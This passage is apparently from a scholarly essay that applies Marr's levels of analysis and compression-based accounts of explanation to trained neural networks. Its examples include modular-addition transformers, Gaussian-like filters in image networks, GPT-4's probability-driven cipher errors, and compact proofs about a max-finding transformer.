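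*Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) suggests one reason such disputes are hard to settle. The Clock's waves explain 81 percent of the variance in artificial scores that follow the Pizza formula exactly, and the reverse comparison also gives 81 percent, so a high percentage alone does not identify the algorithm. A better test is whether adding Pizza terms to a Clock description improves the fit. Adding them raised the variance explained by 19 percentage points for artificial Pizza scores, but by no more than 0.12 points for the trained networks in this study. Nanda and colleagues' figure of 95 percent is well above 81, which favors the Clock for their network's scores, but the modulus was different and a mixture would be hard to rule out.

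### Predicting the runner-up

A detailed account of the parts can also predict which wrong answers come closest to winning. He, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, studied networks without attention that add modulo 23. Each of the 512 units responds to a single frequency, and its contribution to the scores is noisy. With many units at every frequency, most of the noise cancels out. The part that remains comes from a factor like the one in the Pizza formula, squared because their analysis uses units that square their inputs. Multiplying it out gives

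$$\cos^2\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\cos w(a+b-c)=\tfrac12\cos w(a+b-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2a-c)+\tfrac14\cos w(2b-c)$$

The first term favors the right answer, and the other two favor 2*a* and 2*b* half as strongly. So for 5 + 9, the network should rank 14 first, with 10 and 18 tied for second. In a well-trained network, 10 and 18 score well below 14, but they are the mistakes to expect from a weaker one. These mistakes do not follow from the fact that the network adds modulo 23.

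He and colleagues trained their networks with ReLUs, then replaced the ReLUs with other functions without further training. With |*x*|, *x*² or *x*⁴, the network still got every sum right. With *x* or *x*³, it got about 4 percent right, the same as guessing. A ReLU is half of *x* plus half of |*x*|, and the contributions from *x* cancel out across the units, so the network needs only the |*x*| half, which treats positive and negative inputs alike.

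The choice of mathematics can also hide a familiar function. Before 2026, researchers who searched for waves in networks trained on modular multiplication reported that all frequencies were present, with no clear pattern. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) describes a simple pattern that appears when the numbers are relabeled by their discrete logarithms. Modulo 7, for instance, the powers of 3 run through 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, so the discrete logarithm of 2 is 2 and that of 6 is 3. To multiply 2 by 6, one adds 2 and 3 and looks up the fifth power of 3, which is 5, the remainder when 12 is divided by 7. Multiplication thus becomes addition on a smaller clock, and the waves reappear. The earlier networks may well have been computing a familiar function that researchers missed because they had listed the numbers in the usual order.

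However, knowing what to look for can save a lot of work. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) examines a network that takes pictures representing two numbers and generates a picture representing their sum. The study tested the familiar algorithm, a hypothesis that could have turned out false, by checking for the products in the addition formulas, such as cos *wa* cos *wb*. The separate cosines and sines appeared after the attention step, and the products appeared in the feed-forward layer.

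### Blurs and slopes in image networks

Networks that classify photographs contain functions familiar from Marr's work on vision. A convolutional network applies small grids of weights, called filters, at every position in an image. In a depthwise-separable network, each filter works on only one of many parallel versions of the image, called channels, and separate weights then mix the channels. The filters therefore make most of the comparisons between neighboring points.

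*Modelling and analysis of the 8 filters* (Lindeberg, Babaiee and Kiasari, 2025) builds on earlier work in which Babaiee and colleagues sorted millions of such filters by similarity. The filters fell into a few groups that looked like Gaussians and their derivatives, regardless of the network, its training images or the depth of the layer. Babaiee and colleagues then reduced them to eight filters with little loss of performance. One of the eight blurs the image, and another sharpens it by subtracting the Laplacian of a Gaussian, the function in Egan's main example. The other six measure the slope of the brightness, two across the center of the grid and four over very short distances to one side of it.

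A slope filter for a single row of points might have the weights −1/8, −1/4, 0, 1/4 and 1/8. Applying it is equivalent to blurring the row and then taking half the difference between each point's two neighbors. On a row with the intensities 10, 10, 10, 50, 50 and 50, the filter outputs 15 at both points next to the jump. In a uniform region it outputs 0. Someone who recognizes these weights in a network can predict that the filter will respond to a gradual change in brightness, which the Laplacian of a Gaussian ignores.

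Lindeberg and colleagues fitted idealized filters to the eight learned ones, mainly by choosing how wide the blur should be. They then put the idealized filters into a version of ConvNeXt V2 Tiny, a modern image network, and tested it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. Accuracy was almost as good as with filters learned from scratch, and using training to adjust the widths improved it only marginally. The researchers got better accuracy by matching how far the learned filters' weights spread out from the center than by minimizing the weight-by-weight differences.

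The familiar functions cover only a small part of this network. Its 6,624 filters have 49 weights each, or about 325,000 in all, which is roughly 1 percent of the network's weights. Most of the other weights mix channels, and their role has no similarly simple description. Recognizing the filters explains how the network detects changes in brightness, but not how it distinguishes a wolf from a dog. Two networks with similar accuracy may also fail on different photographs.

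Babaiee and colleagues grouped the filters by an automatic method before anyone fitted a formula to them, which reduces the risk that the researchers found Gaussians because they were looking for them. Lindeberg has worked on Gaussian filters for decades, and he and others had derived them mathematically from assumptions about what the first stage of any visual system should do, but that derivation gave no reason to expect the same filters in deeper layers. On a grid of 7 by 7 points, other families of functions could look much the same, such as Gabor functions, which are waves that fade out away from the center. The evidence that these filters blur and measure slopes is stronger than the evidence for the exact formula.

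### Addition in language models

Language models pick up arithmetic from text along with everything else, and researchers have given three different descriptions of how they add.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, argue that several medium-sized models use a version of the Clock. They found that the models represent a number by its position on circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers, together with a value that increases with the number. This combination forms a helix. For 36 + 59, the two numbers are at 6 and 9 on the circle that repeats every 10, and their sum is at 5. The sum is at 95 on the circle that repeats every 100. If a model reads this largest circle inaccurately, its answer should tend to be off by exactly 10, such as 85, because 85 and 95 have the same position on each of the smaller circles.

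Nikankin and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, examined individual units in some of the same models and reached a different conclusion. They found many units that each follow a rough rule, such as being active when the answer lies within a certain range or when one of the numbers has a certain last digit. Each active unit raises the scores of the answers that fit its rule, and the right answer usually ends up with the highest score. They call this a bag of heuristics, meaning a set of rules with no particular order or overall plan. On this account, a model makes a mistake when the rules that apply don't raise the right answer's score enough.

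In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), researchers at the AI company Anthropic traced how their model Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They found one path that estimates the total and another that works out its last digit from the 6 and the 9. Combining the estimate with the last digit, 5, gives 95. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the 1. The researchers traced these paths in a simplified substitute for the model, so the result depends on how closely the substitute matches the original.

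The three descriptions are partly compatible. A position on the circle that repeats every 10 carries the same information as a rule about last digits. A unit that is active for a range of totals could be responding to the peak of a slow wave. In He and colleagues' networks, each unit's contribution is noisy, but the contributions together follow an exact formula. Researchers still dispute whether the units in a language model fit together in this way. If they do, the rules should cover all numbers evenly, and a few frequencies should predict what each unit does. If training produced the rules one at a time, there should be gaps and overlaps that no formula predicts, and a complete explanation of the model's arithmetic would be a long list of rules.

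Research on modular addition also influenced what researchers looked for. Kantamneni and Tegmark took the Clock from that work. Nikankin and colleagues classified single units, an approach likely to produce a list of separate rules. Each method can miss what the other finds.

In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, the philosophers Beckmann and Queloz (2025) use the term "principled understanding" only for a model that stops relying on memorized facts and finds a circuit that connects them. The transformer that adds modulo 113 fits this description well. They also argue that language models run several mechanisms in parallel, and that this makes any understanding they have very different from ours. If so, a language model may use several functions to add, rather than one.

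### Predicting orbits without a law of force

The search for a familiar function can also fail. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits generated from Newton's laws. The transformer learned to predict later positions accurately, even in solar systems outside its training data. The researchers wanted to know whether it had also learned something like Newton's mechanics.

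The researchers looked for Newton's law in how the model generalizes after a little more training on a new task, rather than in its weights, because they consider the insides of large models too hard to interpret. In one test, they trained it further on a small number of examples in which the right output was the force on a planet. A model that already tracked the quantities in Newton's theory should need few examples to learn this, but the model predicted the forces poorly. The researchers then applied symbolic regression, an automatic search for a formula that fits a set of numbers, to the predicted forces. The resulting formulas did not resemble Newton's law and changed from one sample of solar systems to another.

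Good predictions of orbits do not require a law of force. Suppose a planet moves in a circle around a sun at the origin and covers the same angle *δ* at each step. The cosine addition formula then gives each coordinate of its next position from the last two:

$$x_{t+1}=2\cos\delta\;x_t-x_{t-1}$$

For example, if *δ* is 60 degrees, 2 cos *δ* is 1, so a planet whose horizontal coordinate goes from 1 to 0.5 will next be at 0.5 − 1 = −0.5. The earlier positions determine *δ*, so the rule doesn't require masses or a law for how gravity weakens with distance. Kepler likewise predicted elliptical orbits from their geometry, decades before Newton explained them. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) uses this contrast to describe the result and examines why the forces did not emerge.

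Vafa and colleagues conclude that the model uses separate rules of thumb for different tasks instead of one compact theory. They found something similar in a model trained on the board game Othello. When it had to learn new tasks about board positions, its predictions depended more on which moves were legal than on the position itself. But predicting forces is a demanding test, because the force on a planet is proportional to the planet's mass, which has little effect on its path. A model could therefore predict paths very well without having learned anything about masses, which may explain some of the errors in the predicted forces.

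The result is good evidence that this model does not generalize as Newton's theory would, but weaker evidence that it computes nothing familiar, because Vafa and colleagues tested for one theory and did not analyze the weights. The networks trained on multiplication also seemed to have no pattern until someone tried discrete logarithms. Looking inside the orbit model for Kepler's ellipses, or for the rule that extends a circle from two points, might reveal a function that explains both the model's good predictions and its failure on forces.

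## Marr's levels applied to trained networks

Finding a familiar function in the network that predicts orbits would show what the network computes, but it would not answer Marr's question of why the network computes that function. Similarly, a list of every possible basket of goods with its total would fully describe a cash register's function without showing why the register adds instead of multiplying. It adds because of what customers expect. Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, recall Marr's point that customers expect the total not to depend on the order of the items. Customers also expect a free item to leave the total unchanged. Multiplication meets the first condition but not the second, because one free item would reduce the whole bill to zero.

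A network's weights also leave open why it computes the function it does. The transformer that adds modulo 113 does so because Nanda and colleagues rewarded it for correct sums, which is a fact about their experiment, not about the weights. The question is harder for GPT-2 because OpenAI's researchers chose only the training text and the measure of success, not the function.

### Where researchers put the levels

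*Levels of Analysis for Machine Learning* (Hamrick and Mohamed, 2020) applies the levels to a system that learns, rather than to the finished network. One example is DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games. At the computational level, the goal is to choose the actions that earn the most reward. At the algorithmic level, the program uses Q-learning, a method of estimating how much reward each action will eventually bring. The network's architecture and training details belong to the implementation level. But when Hamrick and Mohamed consider the program's image-processing network by itself, they move convolution up to the algorithmic level and put computer hardware at the implementation level.

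Ku and colleagues apply the levels to language models. At the computational level, they ask what problem a model solves and what the ideal solution would be, and they often take the problem from the training objective. At the algorithmic level, they infer a model's algorithms from its behavior, such as its patterns of error, as psychologists do with people. They assign units, circuits and most of mechanistic interpretability to the implementation level. Kelly, in *Beyond Pattern Matching*, also places the training objective at the computational level, but treats circuits as evidence about the algorithmic level, which Kelly thinks nobody has yet described adequately. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) points out that one can always describe this level trivially by naming the forward pass as the algorithm.

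Researchers also disagree about the top level. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026), a paper on AI consciousness, equates it with the input-output mapping. *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?* (Griffiths, Lake and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the abstract problems that people and machines have to solve, and describes those problems with symbolic systems such as grammar and logic. So the top level of a language model may be the function it learned, the objective it learned from, or a problem that has an ideal solution.

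### Three explanations of one mistake

A mistake by GPT-4 shows how much this choice matters. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, asked the model to decode a message in rot-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. The message included "collaborate with otters", which GPT-4 decoded as "collaborate with others". The model got one letter wrong, since "otters" is "bggref" in the cipher and "others" would be "bguref".

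If the top level is the function GPT-4 learned, the explanation is that this function maps this input to an answer containing "others". That is true, but it gives no reason for the answer, and on this description GPT-4 made no mistake.

If the top level is the training objective, the explanation is that training rewarded GPT-4 for predicting text from the internet, where "others" follows "collaborate with" far more often than "otters" does. The output is then a good guess about ordinary text, although the task was not to predict ordinary text.

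If the top level is an ideal solution, whether an output departs from it depends on the problem. An ideal decoder would write "otters", so "others" departs from the ideal, and its cause must lie at another level. But for an ideal reader who sometimes misreads letters, "others" may be the best answer available.

Marr's "why" therefore splits into two questions: how a system came to compute what it does, and why computing that suits the task. Both have the same answer for a cash register, because its designer chose addition to suit the task. The answers differ when GPT-4 is decoding a cipher, because it favors likely text, which suits the prediction it was trained for but not decoding. McCoy and colleagues compare this to the human back, which suffers strain because the mammalian body plan evolved for walking on four legs.

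### Predicting errors from the training task

McCoy and colleagues used the training task to predict such mistakes before testing for them. They start from three facts about a language model: its task is to predict the next word, its examples come from the internet, and it is a neural network, which makes it a statistical system. The task amounts to finding the most probable output for a given input. By Bayes' rule,

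$$P(\text{output}\mid\text{input})\;\propto\;P(\text{input}\mid\text{output})\;P(\text{output})$$

The first factor on the right measures how well the output accounts for the input, and the second measures how common the output is in general. Suppose that "others" is 10,000 times as likely as "otters" after "collaborate with". Suppose also that a reader with a shaky grasp of the cipher thinks "bggref" 1,000 times less likely to stand for "others" than for "otters". Multiplying the two gives odds of 10 to 1 for "others". A reader with a perfect grasp of the cipher would give "others" a first factor of zero, and then its popularity would make no difference. (These odds are invented.)

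Networks rarely assign anything a probability of exactly zero. McCoy and colleagues therefore predicted that a model would be more accurate when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even in tasks where likelihood should not matter. They claim only that the model's behavior should resemble that of a system that weighs answers by how likely they are as text, not that the model itself carries out this calculation.

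In "Embers of Autoregression," McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on 100 sentences from a news site, on versions with some words replaced by unlikely ones, and on shuffled versions of those altered sentences. GPT-4 decoded 51 percent of the ordinary sentences from rot-13, but only 13 percent of the shuffled ones. Its accuracy at reversing lists of words fell from 97 percent when the answer was an ordinary sentence to 53 percent when it was a shuffled one. Ku and colleagues add that, when counting letters, GPT-4 was right 97 percent of the time when the answer was 30 but 17 percent when it was 29, a number that people write less often.

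In a more targeted test, McCoy and colleagues changed one word of an ordinary sentence to a similar but implausible one, as with the otters. Both models wrote the plausible word more often than the correct one. GPT-4 could hardly decode text with a shift of 10 places, and it sometimes produced famous quotations instead, including the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be". We would expect this from the formula, since a reader who learns almost nothing from the letters has only the second factor to rely on.

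They also predicted that models would do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because the training text contains more examples of the common ones. GPT-4's results fit this:

| Task | Common version | Rare version |
|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift cipher | 13 places: about 50% | 2 places: 2% |
| Join one letter from each word | first letters: 76% | second letters: 3% |
| Sort words | alphabetical order: 80% | reverse order: 32% |
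| Calculate with a number | times 9/5, plus 32: 33% | times 7/5, plus 31: 0% |

The common calculation converts Celsius to Fahrenheit. Of the 25 possible alphabet shifts, GPT-4 managed only those of 1, 3 and 13 places, the three most common in a large sample of web text, and scored below 3 percent on each of the others. As a check, GPT-4 also sorted numbers in ascending and descending order, which web texts mention about equally often, and scored 82 and 80 percent.

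Some results do not fit the argument. A shift of 13 is by far the most common in the sample, yet GPT-4 did better with shifts of 1 and 3, perhaps because its training text differed from the sample. With a shift of 2, it once wrote "decryption" where the answer was the more common word "decision", probably because it picked up "decryption" from the instructions, which were about ciphers. The argument also gives only the direction of each effect, not the figures of 51 percent and 13 percent.

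Of the two main predictions, the effect of common tasks is weak evidence for an explanation that depends on next-word prediction in particular, because almost any learner does better with more practice. The effect of likely answers is better evidence, because a program that had simply learned to shift letters would decode shuffled sentences as well as ordinary ones. *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions* (2026) proposes a way to measure a related preference directly. Models receive random letters, which fit every shift equally well, and have to name the shift that produced them, so a steady preference for one shift must come from the model.

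Outsiders could not have derived any of these results from GPT-4's weights, because they do not have the weights. OpenAI's engineers could have derived each of GPT-4's answers, but they would still have had to think of comparing likely answers with unlikely ones.

### Models trained to reason

Since then, companies have trained models to write out long reasoning before answering. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) repeated some of the tests on an early example, OpenAI's o1-preview. The model's accuracy on shift ciphers still ranged from 47 percent for the least likely answers to 92 percent for the most likely. It also tended to write more reasoning for unlikely answers.

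The difference between common and rare tasks had nearly disappeared, but it came back when the researchers made the tasks harder. For instance, o1-preview decoded shifts of 12 and 13 about equally well when the answers were likely sentences, but did worse with 12 when they were not. When forming acronyms, it scored 100 percent with first letters and 99.9 percent with second letters, but used far more reasoning for the second letters.

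McCoy and colleagues regard these results as consistent with their approach. Training for reasoning should improve performance on such tasks, while next-word prediction, which they assume was also part of o1's training, should keep performance sensitive to probability. That is reasonable, but this was a weaker test of the approach than the first study. The approach could also have explained a disappearance of the probability effects, as a result of training for reasoning, or a lack of any improvement, as a result of next-word prediction. To predict how far each effect would shrink, they would have needed to know how much of each kind of training o1 had received, which OpenAI has not published.

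The percentages are also a poor guide to current models. In May 2026, an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics (Quanta Magazine, 2026).

### Predicting when a network starts to memorize

In *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025) studied in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its input. They made numerical predictions, though for small transformers they trained themselves.

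In the simplest of their three settings, each task is an urn that holds balls of several colors in fixed proportions. The researchers generated a set of urns at random and trained a transformer to predict each ball in a sequence from the ones before it. Each sequence was drawn from one urn. The other two settings involved the labels of noisy items and linear relations between numbers.

There are two ideal strategies for the urns. The memorizing predictor uses the proportions in all the training urns to infer which one the balls are probably coming from. The generalizing predictor treats any proportions as possible and relies mainly on the balls drawn so far. Suppose training used only two urns, one with 90 percent red balls and one with 10 percent, and the rest blue. After six red balls and four blue ones, the memorizing predictor puts nearly all its probability on the first urn and gives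 the next ball a 0.89 probability of being red. The generalizing predictor gives it 0.58. The memorizing predictor does better on the training urns but worse on a new urn in which 60 percent of the balls are red.

Earlier researchers had found that transformers often generalize first and memorize later, and that training on a greater variety of tasks delays the change or seems to prevent it. This is puzzling, because training rewards only success on the training tasks, where memorizing is better from the start. Wurgaft and colleagues explain it as a trade-off between accuracy and simplicity. They treat the transformer's prediction as a weighted average of the two strategies, in which the memorizing predictor has the weight

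$$w=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\eta}},\qquad \eta=\gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L-\log 2\,\big(K_M^{\beta}-K_G^{\beta}\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of training steps and $\Delta L$ is the memorizing predictor's advantage on the training tasks. $K_M$ and $K_G$ are the complexities of the memorizing and generalizing predictors. The researchers estimated them by compressing the code and data each predictor needs, so $K_M$ grows with the number of urns. They fitted $\alpha$, $\beta$ and $\gamma$ to the transformers' outputs.

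If $\alpha$ is 1/2, $\gamma\,\Delta L$ is 1, and the whole complexity term is 10, then after 25 steps $\eta$ is 5 − 10 = −5, and the memorizing predictor has a weight of 0.7 percent. Its weight is 50 percent after 100 steps and 99.3 percent after 225. If more urns doubled the complexity term to 20 and changed nothing else, the halfway point would move from 100 steps to 400. Real training takes many more steps but follows the same pattern, in which the simpler predictor has more weight at first and the evidence for memorizing slowly outweighs its advantage in simplicity.

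The researchers fitted the three numbers to some combinations of training time and number of tasks, and also checked the predictions on others. On average, over many networks of different sizes, the formula accounted for 97 percent of the variance in the transformers' outputs for linear relations, with agreement of 0.92 for labels and a rank correlation of 0.97 for urns. The formula also implies that the time before a network switches to memorizing grows faster than the number of tasks. The measured times did grow faster, although the last two deviated from the predicted curve.

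Mathematicians understood both strategies long before transformers existed, so the account comes close to meeting Egan's requirement for the network as a whole. It also gives a reason why the network computes one function early in training and another later.

This account doesn't use the network's weights, but it does use the outputs, which the researchers needed to fit the three numbers. So far it covers only sequences like those in training, in settings where two strategies are enough to describe the network's behavior. Wurgaft and colleagues consider their measure of complexity a crucial limitation, because a strategy with a short program may still be hard for a transformer to implement. A good fit to the outputs also doesn't show that the network contains two predictors and averages them.

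### Behavior that serves no purpose

Both studies explain behavior as a good solution to some problem. According to Ku and colleagues, James McClelland and other advocates of neural networks as models of the mind argued in 2010 that many aspects of human behavior may have no functional explanation. This doubt applies to trained networks too. For example, the residue that Nanda and colleagues removed from their transformer's scores did not help it add. The small transformers produced "keep … in bay" because of how attention heads work, not because the phrase was a good prediction.

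McCoy and colleagues accept that a model's goals will not explain all its properties. They say the architecture also shapes a model, and compare its effects to the blind spot in the human eye, which exists because the optic nerve has to leave the retina somewhere. But a blind spot has no purpose, so citing the architecture goes beyond Marr's "why", which concerns purpose.

Another worry is that almost any behavior is ideal for some problem, so a theorist who chooses the problem after seeing the behavior can never be wrong. For example, "others" is the wrong answer for an ideal decoder but the right one for an ideal reader who misreads letters. Wurgaft and colleagues come close to this when they argue that the question is "under what assumptions" in-context learning is Bayesian, not whether it is. Their account is less open to this worry because three fitted numbers had to work for many combinations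 of tasks and training time. McCoy and colleagues' first study is also less open to it, because its predictions about likely answers could easily have failed.

An ideal solution can also be useful when a network falls short of it. Ku and colleagues describe an experiment in which GPT-4 estimated the probabilities of related events, and its answers systematically broke the rules of probability. One such rule is that the probabilities of an event and its opposite add up to 1. Comparing the answers with the ideal shows researchers which errors they have to explain, but the explanation has to come from another level.

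### Where the algorithm ends and the machinery begins

An algorithm can be described separately from its implementation, just as one can describe how a cash register carries digits without mentioning gears. Ku and colleagues concede that this distinction is less clear in neural networks. Some of the confusion comes from treating the forward pass as hardware, as Kelly does by assigning matrix multiplication to the implementation level. GPT-2's forward pass runs on many kinds of chips, so it is not physical in the way that gears are, but it is not the learned algorithm either.

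Adding a level to Marr's three would help. Ku and colleagues mention that Allen Newell and John Anderson, two founders of cognitive science, separated algorithms from the cognitive architecture that runs them. Under this scheme, the learned algorithm runs on the transformer's fixed operations, which run on chips. Hamrick and Mohamed also considered dividing the algorithmic level in two, as Marr had done with Tomaso Poggio in an early version of his framework.

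Marr's levels separate the questions about a network, but the answer to one question often depends on the answers to the others, even when a level is added. When Zhong and colleagues held a transformer's attention fixed, they found signs of the Pizza algorithm instead of the Clock, so the algorithm changed along with the operations. Explaining "keep … in bay" likewise requires both the structure of an attention head and the phrases in the training text.

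### Explaining a network by its training

Some researchers would explain a network mainly by the architecture, objective, data and learning rule its makers chose. In 2020, the neuroscientists Uri Hasson, Samuel Nastase and Ariel Goldstein compared training to evolution. They argued that large networks fit themselves to an enormous number of examples rather than learning simple rules that people could interpret. The philosopher Rosa Cao and the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins hold that people understand a system when they know how its behavior depends on the factors responsible for it, including the tasks that shaped it. They add that harder tasks have fewer solutions. The thousands of algorithms that fit a tiny XOR network do not contradict this claim, because XOR is an easy task.

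Kelly objects that a training objective constrains a system but does not describe the system that satisfies it. Kelly compares explaining a language model by its objective to describing a river as gravity acting on water, which is true but doesn't explain the river's course. Wurgaft and colleagues' transformers partly support the objection, since the same objective produced one function early in training and another later. But the researchers could predict the change once they also considered the data, the amount of training and a preference for simplicity. The objection is therefore stronger against explanations that cite only the objective than against those that cite everything that went into the training.

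This kind of explanation works best for regularities, such as the fact that GPT-2's wrong last words tend to be good continuations. It also explains some failures, such as why GPT-2 doesn't treat the missing word as the last one. Other failures, such as "keep … in bay", also depend on the architecture.

Capacities are harder to explain. The training text contains encoded messages next to their solutions, including messages in rot-13, which shifts each letter by 13 places. A model that can decode these messages predicts the text better. This explains why GPT-4 might learn to decode them, but not how it does so or whether a particular model will succeed. GPT-3.5 decoded only 21 percent of messages with a shift of 13 and none with any other shift.

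Knowing how a network was trained can also show how different training data would have changed its behavior. McCoy and colleagues' account implies that GPT-4 would have been much better at decoding a shift of 2 if people on the internet had used it as often as a shift of 13. Someone with the weights could change any of them and observe the effect, but would not learn which weights a different collection of texts would have produced. To test the claim directly, researchers would have to train a model on altered text. Wurgaft and colleagues have stronger evidence about causes because they varied the training tasks themselves, while McCoy and colleagues only compared tasks that were already common or rare.

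The makers' choices are not enough to derive a single output, because the weights also depend on the random starting values and the order of the examples. Someone who also had a record of these could repeat the training, recover the weights, and derive that GPT-2 ranks "the" above "Helen". The training code is far shorter than the list of weights, but running it would take much longer than a forward pass. Repeating the training would show where the weights came from, but it would not clarify the role of "Helen" in the prediction.

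## Explanation as compression of what a network learned

The program that trains a network can be far shorter than the list of weights it produces. This matters if explaining something means describing it briefly, as some philosophers and researchers believe. In *Understanding as Compression*, Wilkenfeld (2019) argues that people understand something when they compress information about it into a form their minds can use. They hold a small core of information, which he calls a representational kernel, and can generate from it whatever else they need to know.

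Ayonrinde and Jaburi apply this idea to networks. They give the example of a pendulum, whose position at any moment follows from one equation and the starting conditions, so there is no need to store a list of positions. Random noise can't be shortened this way. In their view, a network succeeds on new data because it has picked up regularities in its training data, and those regularities make a shorter description possible. An explanation of the network's success that states them should therefore take fewer bits than either the weights or a list of everything the network does. The argument gives less reason to think that a short description is an explanation, because a description can be short without stating the regularities in a form that anyone recognizes.

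### Counting the bits

The description length of something is the number of bits needed to state it exactly in a chosen language. One bit records the answer to one yes-or-no question. Specifying one number out of 113 takes about 6.8 bits, since six bits distinguish 64 possibilities and seven distinguish 128.

Nanda and colleagues' transformer learned addition modulo 113. The complete table of answers has 12,769 entries and takes about 87,000 bits. The Python expression `(a+b)%113` gives the same answers in nine characters, or 72 bits at 8 bits per character. The transformer's more than 200,000 weights also determine all the answers, but at 32 bits each they take more than 6.4 million bits, over 70 times as many as the table.

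A rule can save bits even if it makes mistakes, provided that the description also includes the corrections. Statisticians call this a two-part code:

$$\text{total length}=L(\text{rule})+L(\text{exceptions to the rule})$$

Suppose a programmer writes a rule that subtracts 113 only when the total is greater than 113. For the 112 pairs that add up to exactly 113, such as 100 and 13, the rule gives 113 instead of 0. Each correction consists of the two inputs and the right answer, at 6.8 bits per number, so the corrections take about 2,300 bits in total.

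| Description of the 12,769 answers | Bits |
|---|---|
| The network's weights | more than 6,400,000 |
| The full table | 87,000 |
| `a+b-113*(a+b>113)` with 112 corrections | 2,400 |
| `(a+b)%113` | 72 |

The faulty rule is wrong on just under 1 percent of the entries, yet its corrections take about 17 times as many bits as the rule. Together, the rule and its corrections are still much shorter than the table. Each correction contains three numbers and each table entry only one, so the table would be shorter only if a rule got more than a third of the entries wrong.

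Changing the last 113 in the rule to 112 fixes all 112 of these mistakes without making the rule longer. If the mistakes were scattered at random, no such edit would exist. A long list of exceptions can therefore be a sign that someone has overlooked a regularity.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, propose nearly the same sum as a test of explanations. They borrow the physicist David Deutsch's idea that a good explanation is hard to vary. They define an explanation as hard to vary if no small edit can raise the logarithm of the probability it gives to the data, minus its complexity. The negative of that logarithm is the number of bits needed to encode the exceptions, so an explanation passes the test if no small edit shortens its two-part code, and the faulty rule for addition fails it.

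The answers are only part of the transformer's behavior. It also produces about 1.4 million scores for candidate answers, which take 46 million bits to store. The weights take less than a fifth as many bits, so they do compress the scores. Nanda and colleagues' formula with five cosines is far shorter than the weights and accounts for 95 percent of the variance in the scores, but it does little to shorten a description of the exact scores. The remaining deviations are about 4.5 times smaller than the original variation, which saves only roughly 2 of the 32 bits per score. The best compression therefore depends on which behavior one wants to explain and how exactly.

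The 72-bit rule fits any network that adds correctly, whether it uses the Clock, the Pizza or a lookup table. To explain how this network adds, a compressed description has to cover its internal steps as well as its answers.

### Proofs about a network that finds the largest number

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used proofs to test whether knowing a network's internal steps makes a shorter account possible. They trained 151 small transformers to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks got 99.92 percent of the about 16.8 million possible inputs right.

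Each network has one attention head and no feed-forward layer. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it gets by about 3.4, so if the two largest numbers are 52 and 50, the head gives 52 nearly 12 times as much attention as 50.

A proof in this study consists of a program that computes a percentage from the weights, and a mathematical argument that the network's accuracy cannot be lower than that percentage. Gross and colleagues measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations the program carries out. At one extreme, the program runs the network on every input and finds the exact accuracy. At the other, it does nothing and guarantees only that the accuracy is at least zero. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, of which these are four:

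| What the program checks | Operations | Proven accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Every input | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Inputs with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Worst cases for each pair of largest and last number | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, but ignoring how the network's parts vary together | 2 million | 34.9% |

The program that checks only inputs with at most three different numbers works because the attention head's result is a weighted average of what it copies. A mixture of smaller numbers therefore can't push the network further toward a wrong answer than the worst of them would alone. Checking only pairs also required knowing that attention depends almost entirely on the size of the number the head attends to, which made it possible to treat all sufficiently small numbers together and assume the worst of them.

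The two proofs with 2 million operations differ in whether they account for dependencies between the network's parts. Suppose one part adds 10 points to the right answer's score when the last number is even and nothing when it is odd, while another part does the reverse. The total is always 10 points, but a proof that takes the worst case for each part separately can guarantee only 0. Accounting for such dependencies doubled the proven accuracy with about the same number of operations.

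Shorter proofs also left fewer free parameters for the program to fill in by checking the network, about 8,000 for the pairs compared with a billion for the full check. This link between insight and brevity is partly built in, because Gross and colleagues used what they knew about the mechanism to design the short proofs. A comparison between networks gives better evidence. Some proofs treat attention as if it depended only on size, and among proofs of the same kind, the guarantee tended to be higher for networks in which this was closer to the truth. The researchers also failed to shorten the copying part of the proof, apparently because they did not understand how the head copies 64 different numbers using vectors with only 32 entries.

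Compact proofs measure how many operations an explanation saves, and only indirectly how few bits it takes to state. For example, "run the network on every input" is a very short instruction, but carrying it out takes 140 trillion operations.

The method also handles noise poorly. When Gross and colleagues simplified each of the matrices behind the attention scores separately, the leftover errors were small, but they had to assume in the proof that these errors combined in the worst possible way. The resulting limit on the error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, so the proof guaranteed almost nothing. According to *Evaluating Explanations*, nobody yet knows how to get informative guarantees for much larger models.

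### Rival explanations under the same test

Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Modular addition without black-boxes*, used the method on transformers that add modulo 59 with fixed attention, the setting in which Zhong and colleagues proposed the Pizza. Zhong and colleagues had established what the feed-forward layer computes by running it on every pair of numbers, so they had not compressed the layer itself. Yip and colleagues found that its 512 units work like the thin rectangles with which students estimate the area under a curve. Each unit mainly responds to one frequency and has its own angle *φ*. The angles are spread fairly evenly around the circle, so adding up the units gives roughly the same result as an integral:

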